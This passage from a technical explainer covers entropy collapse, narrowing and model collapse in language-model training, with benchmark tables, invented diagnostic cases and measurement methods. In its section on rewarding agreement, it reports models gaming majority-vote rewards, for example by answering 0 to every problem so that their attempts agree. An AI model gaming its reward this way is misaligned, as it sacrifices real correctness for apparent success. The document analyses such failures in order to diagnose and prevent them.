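Clipping can still make the entropy collapse worse. With the usual limit of 20%, raising a rare correct token's probability from 0.010 to more than 0.012 on one batch brings no further gain in the training objective, while a common token's probability can rise from 0.60 to 0.72 before the gain stops. Clip-Higher, introduced with a GRPO variant called DAPO, raises the upper limit to 28%. Xu and colleagues confirmed that reinforcing the tokens stopped by the upper limit would have tended to increase entropy.

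Cui and colleagues proposed two other methods that target the tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves a small fraction of them out of the update. KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities, and *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists a setting that covers 0.02% of all tokens. verl is a training library that includes both methods, and its documentation, *Recipe* (2025), gives their scores on seven maths benchmarks. The table shows the scores on the two sets of AIME problems and the plain average of all seven benchmarks, which differs slightly from the average that verl prints.

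| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 21.2 | 9.6 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Clip-Higher | 18.1 | 11.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Clip-Cov | 22.1 | 15.8 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KL-Cov | 22.6 | 12.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Clip-Higher | 35.6 | 22.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 50.6 |
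| Qwen2.5-32B, KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 51.6 |

The larger model gained much more, especially on the hardest problems. Once GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high.

The 2026 methods adjust themselves during training. STARE gives extra weight to the rarest tokens in correct answers, but only while average entropy is below a target. Luo and colleagues report that it scored 4 to 8 points higher than DAPO on the AIME problems and kept training stable for over 5,000 steps with 7-billion-parameter models. OPEFO, from Xu and colleagues, rebalances the updates in every batch. If the updates that lower entropy total 3 units and those that raise it total 1, OPEFO multiplies the first group by 0.5 and the second by 1.5, so both total 1.5. On two models, it gave the best results of the methods they compared. But holding entropy steady this way also weakens many of the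 updates that remove mistakes, so it may not be the right aim throughout training.

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) varies the clipping limits with each token's probability and over the course of training. One schedule raises entropy in the first half of training, to encourage exploration, and lowers it in the second. The paper reports that such schedules improved scores on several benchmarks.

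Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that the size of the policy gradient cannot exceed twice the entropy, so a model with almost no entropy can barely learn. This is because a group of answers that all get the same reward has no advantages to learn from. If each answer in a group of eight has a 90% chance of being correct, all eight get the same reward 43% of the time. At 99%, this happens 92% of the time. It also happens on a hard problem if the model always gives the same wrong answer, and then the model has no way to discover the right one.

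### Too much entropy

An older remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective. The bonus doesn't depend on correctness, so the model can increase it by producing noise. Suppose a model is certain of the next token, and the bonus leads it to spread 5% of the probability evenly over 50,000 unsuitable tokens. Entropy rises from zero to 0.74 nats. If this happened at every position, a 1,000-token answer would contain about 50 random tokens.

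*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes this failure in a series of runs with a 4-billion-parameter search agent, which answers questions by querying a search engine. In the first run, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. The agent's attempts at each question became more alike, so their rewards did too, and learning stalled without an obvious sign of a fault. Depending on its size, an entropy bonus either failed to stop the fall or raised entropy so far that the text became incoherent. Verma argues that no constant bonus works, because the pressure on entropy changes during training.

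Clip-Higher by itself delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. When Verma combined it with Clip-Cov, entropy stayed between about 0.73 and 0.64 up to step 750. That range is several times the failed run's starting entropy, so a healthy level in one run is not a standard for others.

Verma says the slow decline even helped accuracy, which rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points on two sets of questions between steps 500 and 750. On Verma's 36-question tests, those gains would amount to three and two more correct answers. On 500 questions, the step-750 version scored 7 to 11 points lower than first reported, though it was still the best of the series. The runs show how entropy behaved much more clearly than how much accuracy improved.

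### Rolling back a collapsed run

Tai and colleagues ran into the same problem with a 9-billion-parameter agent that researches questions using web pages and images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use. An early choice, such as which person to investigate, can determine everything the agent finds afterwards, so a small loss of entropy can stop it from pursuing whole lines of research.

One monitoring program classifies a fall in entropy as a collapse only if the reward has also stopped improving. It compares moving averages of both. If the pattern lasts for several checks, it restores a version of the model saved before the collapse and resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

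In the main run, training resumed from step 20, and by step 25 the new branch had higher entropy and better validation scores than the original. This suggests that the agent could still improve beyond the plateau. However, the rollback changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the extra entropy contributed. The final agent also scored higher when it was allowed more tool rounds, with 42.3% at 75 rounds and 35.7% at 50.

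In another of their runs, a stronger model acted as a teacher, and a distillation loss measured how far the agent's token choices departed from the teacher's. With a 75-round limit from the start, both the distillation loss and entropy fell as training continued, but validation accuracy got worse.

### Do trained models solve fewer problems?

Average reward measures success on a single attempt. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, to test whether reinforcement learning makes new problems solvable. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems with 128 attempts than its trained version did.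 Results were similar for code and for maths problems with pictures.

Both results can be true if training makes a model more reliable on some problems but stops it from solving others that it used to solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues saw this happen during training. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. The base model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model could solve.

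A model can guess the answer to a maths problem if it has enough attempts, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school maths problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Coding problems are even harder to solve by luck, because a program has to pass every test.

Lower entropy explains only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty during training left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128.

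*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, a June 2026 reply, argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can overcome this limit. The results in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) suggest another way. Before starting reinforcement learning, Mu, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on correct solutions from a stronger model, choosing those that the smaller model found improbable. Training on these solutions also raises the smaller model's entropy. A fuller version of the method adds an unlikelihood penalty on wrong solutions that the model finds probable. The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks, with k at 128 for five of them and 64 for the sixth.

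| Solutions used for fine-tuning | pass@1 before → after reinforcement learning | pass@k before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 18.1 → 19.4 | 59.1 → 59.5 |
| Random | 20.2 → 22.7 | 64.0 → 62.9 |
| Improbable | 26.2 → 28.4 | 69.0 → 68.2 |
| Improbable, with penalty on errors | 25.6 → 29.0 | 69.4 → 68.8 |

Without fine-tuning, the model scored 6.7 on pass@1 and 42.4 on pass@k, so learning from a stronger model greatly increased both. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 and barely changed pass@k. Several benchmarks have only about 30 problems, so the drops in the last column amount to one or two problems and are weak evidence of a loss.

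There is therefore good evidence that these training runs mainly made models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. The evidence that such runs usually make other problems unsolvable is weaker, and the results don't establish a limit for reinforcement learning in general. The experiments used open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the leading companies train on a much larger scale.

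### Rewarding agreement

When the correct answers are unknown, developers can have a model answer each problem many times and reward every answer that matches the most common one. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer half the time and the correct answer 40% of the time. Training can then raise the share of answers rewarded from about 50% to 100% while accuracy falls from 40% to zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves for a simple case that training drives the most probable answer towards a probability of 1, whether or not it is right.

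*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this outcome in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on AIME problems for which the most common answer was almost always wrong. The share of answers that agreed approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

A model can also learn to make its attempts agree by ignoring the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that, after 846 steps, gave the final answer 0 to different science problems. In one case it correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sucrose but still answered 0. It got the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

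Accuracy can also stop improving. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement rose much faster with majority voting than with true answers, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025), in which models improved at first and then collapsed as they learned to exploit their own votes.

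Even so, majority voting often works nearly as well as true answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain why in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. All the problems in a batch change the same parameters, so a problem's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answers. Suppose each of 256 problems contributes 0.15 units in a direction that improves reasoning generally, plus an error of 1 unit in a random direction. The useful parts add up to about 38 units, while the errors partly cancel and total about 16.

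Wilson and colleagues compared the two kinds of update on the same answers in five models. Averaged over many problems, the updates pointed in the same direction. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Errors did much more damage when they followed a pattern. Randomly reversing 30% of the true rewards left the update's direction unchanged, but reversing the same share according to answer length ruined it.

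This helps explain the failures. A model that answers 0 to everything makes the same error on every problem, so the errors don't cancel. Training repeatedly on a few AIME problems also lets their individual errors build up. Wilson and colleagues' comparison excludes problems where every sampled answer is wrong, because true rewards give no direction there to compare with. Majority voting still reinforces the most common wrong answer on these problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities became much more common as problems got harder, and its method gives more weight to answers that an outside tool has verified.

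### Useful certainty and harmful collapse

In the worked example, removing only the wrong answer would leave the correct answers, A and B, with probabilities of 86% and 14%. Entropy would fall from 0.90 to 0.41 nats, but the ratio between A and B would stay the same. More than half of the original entropy was therefore uncertainty worth removing. Reducing entropy to zero would also remove B. This does no harm to someone who needs only one correct answer, but it matters if B's method is the one that works on the next problem.

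The average also doesn't show where the entropy was lost. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that words which direct the reasoning, such as "because" and "however", tend to have higher entropy than others. Suppose a 1,000-token solution has 20 such decision points with 1 nat of entropy each and 980 routine tokens with 0.05 nats each, for an average of 0.069. If the model becomes certain at every decision point, the average falls to 0.049. If entropy instead stays the same at the decision points but falls to 0.03 nats at each routine token, the average is also 0.049. Only the first change stops the model from trying different approaches. *PEAR* (2025) cites evidence that most of the benefit of RLVR comes from training these high-entropy tokens.

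In Verma's logs, more entropy was not always better. Some runs learned productively at low entropy, and in one run without Clip-Cov, accuracy fluctuated while entropy stayed high.

Certainty also does harm when it exceeds accuracy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were also more poorly calibrated. If a model is right 70% of the time but gives nearly the same answer on every attempt at a question, comparing its attempts no longer shows which answers to doubt.

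## Which measurements tell these failures apart?

A short series of comparisons can usually identify the cause of bad output, but no single measurement can, since training loss falls in most of these failures. The comparisons show whether a different decoder fixes the fault, which kinds of text the model has become worse at predicting, and whether its answers have become too similar. The decoder comes first because it is easy to change and affects every later measurement of generated text.

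### Change the decoder

The first step is to run the model twice on a fixed set of prompts, once with greedy decoding and once by sampling at temperature 1, with top-k, nucleus sampling and repetition penalties turned off. Samples at temperature 1 follow the probabilities the model learned, so they show what it writes when decoding settings don't alter those probabilities. Running an earlier version of the model on the same prompts shows whether the problem began with the new weights.

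If the text is bad only under greedy decoding, the decoding method is probably the cause. Nguyen (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Harry Potter novels and had it continue passages from them. With greedy decoding, 58.4% of the four-word sequences in a continuation were repeats. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 cut this to 1.0%, close to the novels' 0.7%.

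If the greedy text is good but the samples become nonsensical, the unreliable tail is a more likely cause, and truncating it should help. If both are bad, the model has learned something wrong. If the greedy text and the samples hardly differ, the model's probabilities have concentrated on one answer, which suggests narrowing or entropy collapse.

### Measure loss on several kinds of text

The next step is to compare the loss on four kinds of text: the training data, fresh text from the same source, fresh human text, and rare kinds of human text. The first two differ only in whether the model trained on them, so a wide gap in loss between them means memorisation. If the model predicts fresh text from the training source well but has become worse at predicting human text, the training data are probably narrower than human writing.

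Rare text needs its own loss figure because, as in the earlier examples, the average can hide a large rise in loss on that text. It is best to choose the rare texts before training, by subject, language or type of document. Choosing the texts with the highest loss under the earlier model would be misleading, since some of those losses are high only because of that model's quirks and would fall under almost any other model.

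After preference training or reinforcement learning, the loss on ordinary human text may rise simply because developers have trained the model to write differently, so a rise alone doesn't show a fault.

### Score the outputs

A frozen earlier version of the model can score the new version's outputs by their average surprise. As with training loss, this score equals the entropy of the outputs plus the KL divergence from the outputs to the earlier model. It can therefore fall because the new model writes more like the old one or because its outputs have become less varied. A healthy score is close to the score the earlier model gives human text.

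Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, show that an average score can completely miss a loss of variety. They gradually replaced 3,000 web texts with copies of a single text. Perplexity under an outside model fell from 14.1 to 8.9, which would normally count as an improvement. The entropy of the word frequencies inside each text, a common companion measure, stayed at about 5.44. Both measures are computed on one text at a time, so neither can show that the texts are identical. The final 8.9 is the perplexity of the copied text, and copying a less predictable text could have raised the score instead.

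A histogram of the scores would have shown the copying, because every copy gets the same score. It would also show the pattern Shumailov and colleagues found, with many very predictable texts and a few very strange ones.

The scoring model has its own biases. When GPT-2 Large scored text from four sizes of GPT-2, it gave its own text a perplexity of 7.5 and text from the larger GPT-2 XL a perplexity of 8.5. This bias matters less when one frozen model is used to track changes over time, but it makes comparisons between models unfair.

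Models that grade answers have similar biases. In *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to grade generated biographies. It gave instruction-tuned models such uniformly high grades that the researchers left those models out when comparing the grades with other measures. Judges can also disagree about how much better one method is, as ChatGPT and Claude did in Ren and Sutherland's tests. Using judges from several model families and checking some of their grades against human ratings reduces the risk of being misled.

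Measuring the entropy of the model's next-token predictions on both human text and its own text also helps tell these failures apart. If entropy is 2.5 nats on human text but 0.1 on the model's own, the model still spreads probability over several tokens when it continues human writing but not when it continues its own, which points to a loop. An entropy of 0.3 nats on both means that the model puts most of its probability on a single token almost everywhere. If entropy on its own text climbs well above its loss on human text as the output gets longer, the writing is probably becoming incoherent.

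### Compare the outputs with each other

Repetition within an output and sameness across outputs need separate measurements. Nguyen also trained GPT-2 with the unlikelihood penalty. With greedy decoding, only 0.4% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats. But its continuations of different passages were more alike than the ordinary model's. Self-BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences each output shares with the others, was 0.78, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary model. The stories tended to turn to the Ministry of Magic or getting back to Hogwarts, whatever the passage.

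This result comes from a master's thesis on one small model. Across all the decoders Nguyen tried, the two kinds of training resulted in about the same trade-off between quality and variety. But a developer who measured only repetition would have thought the penalised model's greedy text was far more varied. Measuring similarity both among repeated answers to one prompt and between answers to different prompts is also useful, because either can change without the other.

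For tasks with checkable answers, the developer should separate correct answers from incorrect ones before measuring sameness, since removing varied mistakes also makes answers more alike. The next step is to plot pass@k for a range of k. If a model has answered a problem more than k times, an unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − (number of ways to pick k wrong answers)/(number of ways to pick any k answers)

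With 2 correct answers out of 16, pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 45%. If the new model's pass@k curve starts above the earlier model's and ends below it, the new model has narrowed in the way Yue and colleagues found.

In preference training, developers should log the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers separately, because the DPO loss depends only on how much the two change relative to each other. If the chosen answers become less likely, developers should read samples to find out what the model is producing instead. In reinforcement learning, falling entropy is most worrying when the reward has stopped rising.

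### The expected patterns

In the table, E marks a direction found in experiments and I marks one inferred from the mechanism. An equals sign means little or no change, and a dash means no clear prediction. Except in the second column, outputs are sampled at temperature 1, and changes are relative to a comparable model without the problem.

| Mechanism | Does sampling at temperature 1 fix it? | Training loss or reward | Loss on fresh human text | Loss on rare text | Earlier model's surprise at outputs | Entropy on own text | Repetition within outputs | Sameness across outputs | Correctness or quality | What would rule it out |
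|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding fault | yes E | = I | = I | = I | = I | = I | = I | = I | = I | Samples at temperature 1 have the same fault |
| Learned looping | partly E | loss ↓ I | = E | – | ↓ I | ↓ E | ↑ E | – | ↓ I | Greedy text repeats no more than human text |
| Memorisation | no I | loss ↓ E | ↑ late or never E | – | – | ↓ I | = I | – | – | Outputs contain no long passages from the training data |
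| Collapse on generated data | no E | loss ↓ E | ↑ E | ↑ I | mostly ↓, some ↑ E | ↓ I | varies E | ↑ E | ↓ E | Training on as much human data gives the same result |
| Narrowing in fine-tuning | no E | loss ↓ I | ↑ I | ↑ I | – | ↓ I | = or ↓ E | ↑ E | pass@1 ↑, pass@k ↑ less or ↓ E | Correct answers vary as much as before |
| Likelihood displacement | no I | loss ↓ E | – | – | – | – | – | – | ↓ if few answers are right E | The chosen answers' probability holds or rises |
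| Reward over-optimisation | no I | reward ↑ E | – | – | – | – | – | – | ↑, then ↓ E | Fresh human ratings keep rising with the reward |
| Entropy collapse | slightly E | reward ↑, then flat E | – | – | – | ↓ E | – | ↑ E | pass@1 ↑, pass@k flat or ↓ E | Reward and pass@k keep rising as entropy falls |

Collapse and fine-tuning narrowing have similar entries in the loss columns. They differ mainly in where the training data came from and whether individual answers got better or worse. The entries for loss on rare text are all inferences, because few experiments have measured it directly. Most of the experimental entries come from small models, so they are more reliable for the direction of a change than for its size.

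### Three invented diagnoses

The numbers in these three cases are invented.

In the first case, a story-writing model has become repetitive. Its training loss is 2.45 nats, down from 2.60 in the previous version, and its developers suspect overfitting. But its loss on fresh human text has also fallen, from 2.70 to 2.58, which is evidence against overfitting. The developers run both versions with both decoders and measure the share of repeated four-word sequences.

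| Version (invented data) | Greedy decoding | Sampling at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous | 40% | 1% |
| New | 41% | 1% |

The previous version loops just as much with greedy decoding, so the new weights are not the cause. The developers find that a software update set the temperature to zero. They change it back to 1, leaving the weights alone, and repetition in the live product drops to 1%, which confirms a decoding fault.

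In the second case, a developer trained one model on human-written articles and its successor on articles the first model wrote. The successor's writing is bland with either decoder.

| Loss in nats per token (invented data) | First model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Its training data | 2.45 | 1.70 |
| Fresh text from the same source | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| Fresh human text | 2.50 | 2.80 |
| Rare human text | 3.40 | 4.60 |

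The successor's loss is only 0.05 nats higher on fresh articles by the first model than on the articles it trained on. The first model's gap was the same, so the successor has not memorised more, and memorisation does not explain why training loss fell while loss on human text rose. The successor's training data were easier to predict, which suggests model collapse from training on generated data.

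To confirm this, the developer retrains the successor from the same starting point, with the same number of tokens and passes, but on human articles. The losses on fresh and rare human text return to 2.50 and 3.40. The amount of data has to be equal because otherwise the improvement could come from having more text. The developer also trains the successor on articles that the first model wrote by plain sampling instead of at a low temperature. The loss on human text rises only to 2.58, so most of the damage came from the decoder narrowing the data.

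In the third case, fine-tuning raised a coding assistant's pass@1 from 62% to 78% on 200 problems, but users complain that it always takes the same approach. Pass@16 fell from 90% to 88%. The average embedding distance between all answers fell from 0.30 to 0.12, and the distance between correct answers fell from 0.18 to 0.11. About 39% of the overall drop (0.07 out of 0.18) is therefore real narrowing, and the rest comes from removing mistakes. The drop in pass@16 is four problems and could be chance, so the distance between correct answers is stronger evidence of narrowing.

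The developers first try a temperature of 1.2. The distance between answers rises to 0.16, but the distance between correct answers stays at 0.11, and pass@1 drops to 74%. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, explain why a higher temperature often fails like this. At most points in a text, only a few tokens are acceptable, and a higher temperature moves probability to the thousands that are not. If 20 acceptable tokens share 95% of the probability equally and 49,980 others share the remaining 5%, a temperature of 1.2 reduces the acceptable tokens' share to 76%. Verine and colleagues recommend first training a model to cover more of human writing, then lowering the temperature if quality matters more than diversity.

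The developers repeat the fine-tuning with the same problems and number of examples, but take the solutions from five sources instead of one. The distance among correct answers recovers to 0.16, and pass@1 is 77%. This confirms that the single-source examples narrowed the answers while also improving them. Someone who needs only one working program may be happy with the original fine-tuned model.

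### Compare whole sets of outputs with human text

MAUVE is a widely used score for how closely a set of outputs resembles a set of human texts. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, introduced it to detect both text that people would be unlikely to write and human text that a model fails to cover. The calculation has four steps:

1. A language model such as GPT-2 Large turns every text into an embedding.
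2. A clustering program sorts the human and generated embeddings together into groups, 500 by default.
3. The share of texts in each group gives one distribution for the human texts, P, and one for the outputs, Q.
4. The program mixes P and Q in varying proportions and measures the KL divergence from each of them to the mixture, R.

Each mixture R gives one point on a curve, with coordinates e^(−5 × KL from Q to R) and e^(−5 × KL from P to R). MAUVE is the area under this curve, and it reaches 1 only when P and Q match.

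On MAUVE, greedy text from GPT-2 XL scored 0.016, pure random samples 0.882 and nucleus samples 0.940, which agrees with earlier findings about their quality. Ranking text by how close its perplexity is to that of human text would have put the greedy text above the random samples. Deliberately bad text, made of random tokens followed by tokens chosen to bring the perplexity to the human level, would also have rated well by that measure, but it scored only 0.06 on MAUVE.

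A single score can't show whether a model's outputs are too narrow or include irrelevant text. Suppose human texts split evenly between two groups, and one model writes only the first kind. If R is an equal mixture of the model's outputs and the human texts, the KL divergence to R is 0.288 nats from the outputs and 0.144 from the human texts. A second model spreads its outputs evenly over both groups and two irrelevant ones. This swaps the two divergences and mirrors the rest of the curve, so both models get the same MAUVE score. Le Bronnec and colleagues found nearly identical scores for two sets of news articles in a similar test. The human reference set covered world news and sport, while one of the two sets covered only world news and the other covered four subjects.

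To fix this, they measured precision and recall separately, using 4,000 texts from each source. The program draws a ball around the embedding of each human text that reaches its fourth-nearest human neighbour. Precision is the share of generated texts that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of human texts that fall inside balls drawn the same way around the generated texts. In the simplified example, the first model has 100% precision and 50% recall, and the second has the reverse.

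When Le Bronnec and colleagues had models continue web pages, instruction-tuned models had higher precision and lower recall than their base models. This is the pattern seen when fine-tuning narrows a model's outputs. For generated biographies, recall recovered strongly when the prompt contained more examples, so users could still get some of the missing variety by changing the prompt.

These measures have weaknesses too. The ball around an unusual human text can be large enough to include many poor outputs. Recall also measures only whether a kind of text appears, so a model that writes the same story 90% of the time could score well if the remaining 400 outputs are varied enough. Verine and colleagues use a version that compares how densely each distribution covers a region, which is more sensitive to such imbalances.

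MAUVE scores from different studies are rarely comparable. *GEMCo* (2026) reports a score of only 0.060 between the shorter and longer messages in one set of real counselling data, and notes that MAUVE rises with sample size. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) notes that some studies used embedding models that cut texts off after 75 to 256 tokens, and that weaker embedding models can inflate the score. Kornhardt and colleagues found that MAUVE missed random tokens near the beginning of a text. However, Pillutla and colleagues obtained almost the same rankings with 100 to 5,000 clusters. MAUVE is therefore more useful for ranking models within one set-up, using equal numbers of texts of the same length, than as an absolute grade. Scoring two separate sets of human texts against each other in the same set-up gives a realistic upper limit.

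Kornhardt and colleagues propose a replacement, SOL, which compares the model's internal representations of every token instead of one embedding per text. SOL rose sharply in their copying experiment. Its rank correlation with human ratings of eight GPT-2 set-ups was 0.881, compared with 0.857 for MAUVE with the same embedding model. With only eight set-ups, swapping two neighbours in the ranking can change the correlation by that much.

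### Look for generated text in the training data

Collapse on generated data requires generated data, so a developer who suspects it should estimate how much the corpus contains. Detectors make mistakes on individual documents, but a corpus-wide estimate can correct for their average error:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate)/(detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 30% of pages and catches 90% of the generated ones. If it wrongly flags 5% of human pages, the true share of generated pages is about 29%; if it wrongly flags 10%, the share is 25%. The estimate is only as accurate as those error rates, which vary with language and type of text.

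In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million web pages. They estimated the false-positive rates partly from pages collected before 2022, when almost none could contain text from a language model. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% among pages on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% among those on the least linked, so the share in a developer's dataset depends on which pages the developer keeps.

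A different method avoids classifying documents at all. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) estimates the probability of each document under a distribution of human text, P, and one of AI text, Q. It then finds the share α that makes the whole corpus most probable, by maximising

Σ ln[(1 − α) P(document) + α Q(document)]

Suppose a word occurs in 2% of human sentences, 10% of AI sentences and 4% of the sentences in the corpus. From that word alone, the best estimate of α, the share of AI sentences in the corpus, is 25%. Real estimates combine many words. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) gives the unreliability of detectors on single documents as the reason to prefer this approach. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports an error below 3.5% in earlier tests.

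Screening a corpus for signs of generated text can also flag repetitive human writing. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a corpus by how far its vocabulary, rare phrases and predictability depart from those of known human text. Its threshold was meant to flag 5% of human samples by mistake, but it flagged 21% of legal, clinical and encyclopedic ones. Setting the threshold with separate human samples brought this down to about 4%. The tests were tiny, used mostly artificial documents, and included no text from models trained on other models' output.

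To show that generated text caused a decline, a developer has to train a comparison model without it. Even an accurate measure of how much of the training data is generated isn't enough, since Kang and colleagues' models learned faster when a third of their data consisted of web pages rewritten by a language model.

### Check for reused random seeds

A mistake in the sampling software can look like rapid model collapse. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, September 2026) traced one such mistake to vLLM, a popular program for running language models. To sample a token, vLLM draws a random number for each token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers. If a developer uses one seed for a whole batch of prompts, every prompt gets the same numbers at each step, so tokens with low numbers appear at the same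 position in unrelated texts.

Reusing the seed in the next generation makes this much worse. Training raises the probability of the tokens that happened to be sampled, and the same random numbers then tend to select them again. Liu and Han tested all four combinations with the 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM-2. In each generation, they fine-tuned the base model on 2,100 texts written by the previous generation's model. The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were unique.

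| One seed for the whole batch? | Same seeds in every generation? | At the start | After three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Yes | No | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| No | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Six other models also lost variety quickly when every prompt and generation used the same seed, but kept it when each prompt had its own seed. The effect didn't appear at a temperature of 0.7. Most of the results come from single runs of models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

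This problem probably occurs outside the laboratory. In data released with a 2025 study of model collapse by Kazdan and colleagues, three-quarters of the rows from one round contained texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. That fits the study's code, which sent 64 identical prompts at a time with one seed setting. Liu and Han don't establish how much this affected the study's conclusions. Reused seeds can't explain Shumailov and colleagues' main results, because that study generated text with beam search, which uses no random numbers.

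When all the prompts shared a seed, 6% to 9% of the first outputs from five models began with the same three words as an output for a different prompt. With separate seeds, the share was at most 0.3%. Giving every request its own seed fixes this problem.

Separate seeds did not prevent every failure. Three of the eight models became incoherent within three generations, and one produced mostly strings of symbols. Almost all the four-word sequences in their outputs were still unique, so the models would have looked healthy on a measure of variety alone. The outputs' perplexity under an outside model rose enough to reveal the problem.

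### When there is more than one cause

When causes combine, their joint effect may be much larger than the sum of their separate effects. Liu and Han tested this by running both the original StableLM-2 and the damaged third-generation model with each way of setting seeds.

| Model | Separate seeds | One shared seed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.999 | 0.981 |
| Third generation, trained with a reused seed | 0.822 | 0.153 |

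With the original weights, sharing a seed lowered the share of unique sequences by 0.018. With separate seeds, the damaged weights lowered it by 0.177. The shared seed and damaged weights together lowered it by 0.846, more than four times the sum of their separate effects. A developer who switched to separate seeds but kept the damaged weights would see most of the variety return and might stop there, even though 46% of the outputs still began with the same phrase.

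For this reason, it helps to run both the old and new weights with each decoder, as in the first invented case, instead of changing one thing and attributing all the improvement to it. The same approach works for training data and training method, though each combination then requires a new training run.

The developer should check seeds and decoder settings first, because they take minutes to change and can distort every measurement of output. The losses come next, because they don't depend on the decoder and can distinguish memorisation from narrower data. Retraining comes last because it costs the most, and the developer should make only one change at a time to the data, the reward or the preference pairs. After each correction, the developer should repeat the earlier measurements on the same prompts, because removing one fault can expose another. If a faulty decoder also generated the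 training data, the developer has to fix the decoder, generate the data again and retrain from a version of the model that was not trained on the faulty text.
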